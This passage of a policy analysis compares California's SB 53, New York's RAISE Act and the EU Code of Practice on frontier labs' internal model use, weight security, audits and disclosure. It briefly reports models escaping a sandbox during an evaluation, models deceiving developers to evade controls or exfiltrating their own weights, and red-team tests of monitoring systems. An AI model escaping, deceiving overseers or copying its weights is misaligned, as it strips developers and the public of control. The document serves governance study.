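- how it reviews risks and safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company
- how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that gets around oversight

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a weapons attack that a model helped with, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition covers storing models as well as using them, so a lab should arguably also plan for the theft of a model it has shelved.

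Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, and the public can't see them. A late amendment removed the assessments from the bill's public disclosure rules, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

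SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on a particular model only when they deploy it, which means making it available to third parties. Giving outside evaluators access to a model doesn't count as deployment. Anthropic has no plan to release Model 2, so the company wouldn't have to publish a report on it as long as the model stays inside the company.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of California's requirements. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly stricter about the framework, which must describe "in detail" how a developer handles each topic. A developer also needs the state's agreement to report less often than every three months. Davis Polk, a law firm, lists other differences, including faster incident reports and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with $1 million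 in California.

The most important difference may be that New York is setting up an office that can write rules. That office may consider additional reporting requirements, so even without a new law, it could probably ask labs how many people can access their model weights.

Neither California nor New York requires a lab to report every theft of weights. Theft of weights, or unauthorized access to them, counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government quietly copied an unreleased model tomorrow, the lab would not have to file an incident report in California or, next year, in New York. This condition may come from another late amendment, mentioned in the California analysis, that narrowed some types of incident to those that cause actual harm.

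It is less clear whether the two laws cover OpenAI's July incident. Both also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. The models escaped during a cybersecurity evaluation, and lawyers could dispute whether that evaluation was designed to elicit what they did.

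SB 53 also helps outsiders learn about a lab's security from its staff. It protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe the lab has broken the law and report it to the attorney general. A security engineer who knows that the lab ignores its published rules for protecting model weights could use this protection. A contractor probably couldn't, because a late amendment removed contractors from the bill. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

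### The European Union

The EU's AI Act legally requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from their most capable models. Delaney and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify whether these include risks from internal use. A Code of Practice sets out the requirements in more detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Companies that don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply.

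The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is clearer about internal use. Its glossary defines the "use" of a model to include use by the company that made it. Its definition of insider threats covers disgruntled employees, senior managers, senior researchers, industrial spies who have joined the company, and models that copy out their own weights, as well as accidental leaks.

The Code describes non-state outside attackers as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. This matches RAND's OC3 category almost exactly, so a lab that follows the Code should aim for roughly SL3 against them.

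The Code also lists specific security measures. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that companies must prevent unauthorized copying of weights to unmanaged devices and protect weights in storage, including temporary storage. They must also limit physical access to the people who need it and inspect sites for unauthorized devices. The provisions on insider threats include background checks on employees and contractors, as well as protection against theft or sabotage by models.

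A company can replace a listed measure with another, but it must explain to the EU's AI Office how the alternative achieves the same objective. This explanation must go in a "Model Report", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act. The report must also cover all the model's security measures and how closely they match guidance such as RAND's report on securing weights. It includes any available independent security reviews. The AI Office receives the report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions.

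The weakness is that the Model Report is due only when a company puts a model on the market, with a possible delay of 15 business days. By then staff may have used the model for weeks or months, and a model that never reaches the market may never get its own report. A report on a released model must describe its role in developing and checking other models, so the AI Office will learn something about internal use, but often late.

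| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Now | From 1 January 2027 | Now, to companies that signed it |
| Security of unreleased weights | Publish a plan and follow it | Publish a detailed plan and follow it | Use the listed measures or justify alternatives |
| Reports on internal use | Confidential summaries, normally every three months | The same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | Part of the report due at a model's release |
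| Theft of weights | Report within 15 days if someone is killed or injured | Report within 72 hours if someone is killed or injured | Report within five days, even if nobody is hurt |

### Why a published plan is not a minimum standard

The state laws penalize labs for not doing what they promised, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little. Suppose one lab promises that two people will approve every request to read its model weights and that each permission will expire after 48 hours, while another promises only "appropriate access controls". If both labs then let an engineer keep standing access for a year, the first has clearly broken its plan and faces a penalty, but the second can argue that its controls were appropriate.

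A published plan is still better than none. A lab that materially weakens its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can see that it has lowered its standards. It also can't make materially misleading statements about whether it is following the framework, though there is an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A lab probably has more to fear from the publicity than from the fines, since $1 million is only 0.1% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run.

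OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the plan it published to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code, shows how hard it can be to prove that a lab has breached its own framework. In May 2026, OpenAI stated there that model execution is "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default". Two months later, its models escaped the sandbox and reached the internet. The protections OpenAI had described did exist, but they failed. A rule requiring labs to test such barriers against their strongest models would have been more useful than one requiring labs to describe them.

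### What the companies promise

Besides the approvals and access reviews described earlier, OpenAI's framework includes screening and regular training for employees and contractors, monitoring for unusual activity, rate limits on interfaces to unreleased weights, and attack tests by outside parties. It lists many of these as examples, without numbers or deadlines.

The framework is narrower than SB 53 on the risks of internal use. Its process for assessing risks applies to models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. SB 53 mentions circumvention only as one example of a risk from internal use. Another is an employee using an unreleased model to plan an attack, which OpenAI's wording doesn't obviously cover.

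When OpenAI (2026) announced the framework, it said its separate Preparedness Framework covers internal practices that go beyond the law. The company's stricter rules may well be in that separate document, but California can most easily enforce the one OpenAI has named as its legal framework.

Anthropic has been more open about what it can't do. In its February 2026 risk report, it wrote that sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope for ASL-3". It later blocked outgoing traffic from its clusters, which makes theft harder for any insider, but its announcement did not claim that the change would stop a trained spy with legitimate access.

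The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the EU Code. Anthropic's category of sophisticated insiders includes people with persistent access to systems that process weights. The Code's definition of insider threats includes senior members of the research team, who may well have that access. A lab that followed the Code but excluded these people would have to explain why to the AI Office.

Google DeepMind's public commitments on internal use are less definite. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which Delaney and colleagues cite, gives "illustrative" safeguards rather than firm commitments for high-stakes internal deployments in which a model might undermine human control. Google DeepMind's SL2 claim for Gemini 2.5 doesn't cover insiders.

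Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rely heavily on their own governance bodies to decide whether their safeguards are good enough. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, lists Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, several internal councils at Google, and a safety group at OpenAI that reports to the company's leaders and a board committee. These bodies can ask hard questions, but they can't give outsiders much assurance by themselves.

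### What an insider-risk report would contain

SB 53 and the RAISE Act let labs decide what goes into their confidential summaries. Delaney and colleagues propose a common format for these summaries, which would also suit the EU Code. A lab would argue that its internal use is acceptably safe by considering whether an insider has the means, motive and opportunity to do serious harm. It would assess means by comparing its internal model with public ones, because a spy gains little from a model that anyone can already use.

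The evidence on insiders would go into a separate confidential annex. The table shows what part of that annex might look like for the lab in the earlier examples, which has 2,000 employees, 60 of whom can access the weights. These figures and all the other entries are invented.

| What the lab reports | Example entry | What a regulator might ask |
|---|---|---|
| People with each kind of access | 1,900 can prompt the model, 150 can fine-tune it and 60 can reach the weights | Why was the last figure 40 three months ago? |
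| People who can use versions with weaker filters | 35, including 12 contractors | Do all the contractors still need them? |
| Monitoring | The lab logs all use of the model and scans 80% of the logs for unusual patterns | What is in the other 20%? |
| Attack tests | Testers with a researcher's login reached a checkpoint in nine days | Has the lab fixed the problem and repeated the test? |
| Security violations | 14, none apparently malicious | Did most of them come from one team? |
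| Staff flagged as possible risks | Six, of whom five were cleared | How long did each case take? |

Delaney and colleagues propose that a lab write a full report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. If a serious incident undermined its safety argument, the lab would have 14 days to submit a new one. Otherwise it would update the report every three months. In each report, the lab would also give the best arguments against its conclusions and explain any missing evidence, so that a regulator could tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

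The format would make the summaries much easier to compare, but a regulator would still depend on the lab to count honestly and carefully. In the earlier example, only 20 of the 60 people were on the approved list. A lab might report 20 in good faith, and the regulator could not detect the mistake from the annex.

### Why audits should cover research systems

Brundage and colleagues argue that audits of AI companies should cover internal deployment and information security as well as public products, because a model can cause harm without ever being released. They define an audit as independent checking of a company's claims, with deep and secure access to information that isn't public. For example, an auditor could check the access system itself to find people missing from the company's list of who has access.

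OpenAI's July incident is a good argument for this scope, because the internal evaluations lacked safeguards that the public products had. A June audit of the products could have been favourable and missed the problem.

Small tests of this kind have already worked. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research later found others at OpenAI. Neither test was a full audit, but both examined systems that ordinary customers can't reach.

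Brundage and colleagues recommend the second of their four levels of assurance as a near-term goal for the leading labs. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them and look at risks across the whole organisation. The auditors' conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed, which matters especially in a research environment, where an accurate list of checkpoints may be out of date within a week.

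Auditors need independence as well as access. A lab that pays its auditor can choose a lenient one, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also suggest creating a public body to audit the auditors.

The law doesn't require any of this yet. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but the final law requires developers only to describe how they use third parties. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would require a yearly outside review of whether a developer follows its own framework. The reviewer would see the unredacted documents and judge whether the redactions were proper. This would make false promises much riskier, though a lab with a weak framework could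 still pass.

Three broader federal proposals would each let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by 4 December 2026, according to the publication Transformer.

Voluntary audits may arrive sooner. In September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

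The companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, which is an odd order, but the content of the standards will matter more than the timing. Standards that cover research clusters could give the leading US labs their first common minimum for internal security, though it would not be legally binding. If the standards cover only products, auditors could meet every deadline without examining the copies of the weights that staff use.

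### Does disclosure help attackers?

Publishing details of a lab's security could help someone defeat it, which is why Delaney and colleagues want the insider annex to stay confidential. They note that companies rarely publish attack test results for the same reason. An AI model trying to escape control might also read the report.

Charnock and colleagues worry that if a lab reveals a large shift of computing power to internal use, its competitors might speed up their own research in response.

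One proposal is to give the public a short summary and give regulators and trusted outside experts the rest through secure channels. A lab could also delay disclosing some facts, such as how an internal model is related to a public one, until they are less sensitive. SB 53 already works somewhat like this. A developer may redact its published documents to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets, but must describe and justify what it removes and keep the unredacted version for five years.

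Confidential reporting answers most of the objection, but it creates a new target for foreign intelligence agencies, because an office that holds reports from every leading lab can tell which one has the weakest defences. California requires its office to restrict the reports to people with a specific need to see them. Regulators would reduce the risk further by reading the most sensitive parts at the lab and not keeping copies.

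Secrecy also protects labs less from insiders than from outsiders. A researcher learns the approval rules by using them, and an administrator may know what the logs record. Keeping these details from the public does little to stop either of them, although it does keep outsiders from learning whom to bribe.

It is harder to decide whether to publish an overall result, such as an auditor's finding that a lab has reached SL2 but not SL3. A thief could use the finding to choose the easiest lab to steal from. But capable thieves can often work this out by probing several labs, while customers, investors and lawmakers can't. A reasonable compromise is to tell the lab and the regulator first, allow a fixed time for fixes, and then publish the result whether or not the lab has made them.

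For now, outsiders can check very little. They can read a lab's framework, watch for changes, and compare its promises with the incidents that become public. From 1 January 2027, California must publish yearly totals of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. But a theft of model weights that injures nobody doesn't count as a critical safety incident, so a total of zero would not rule out theft.
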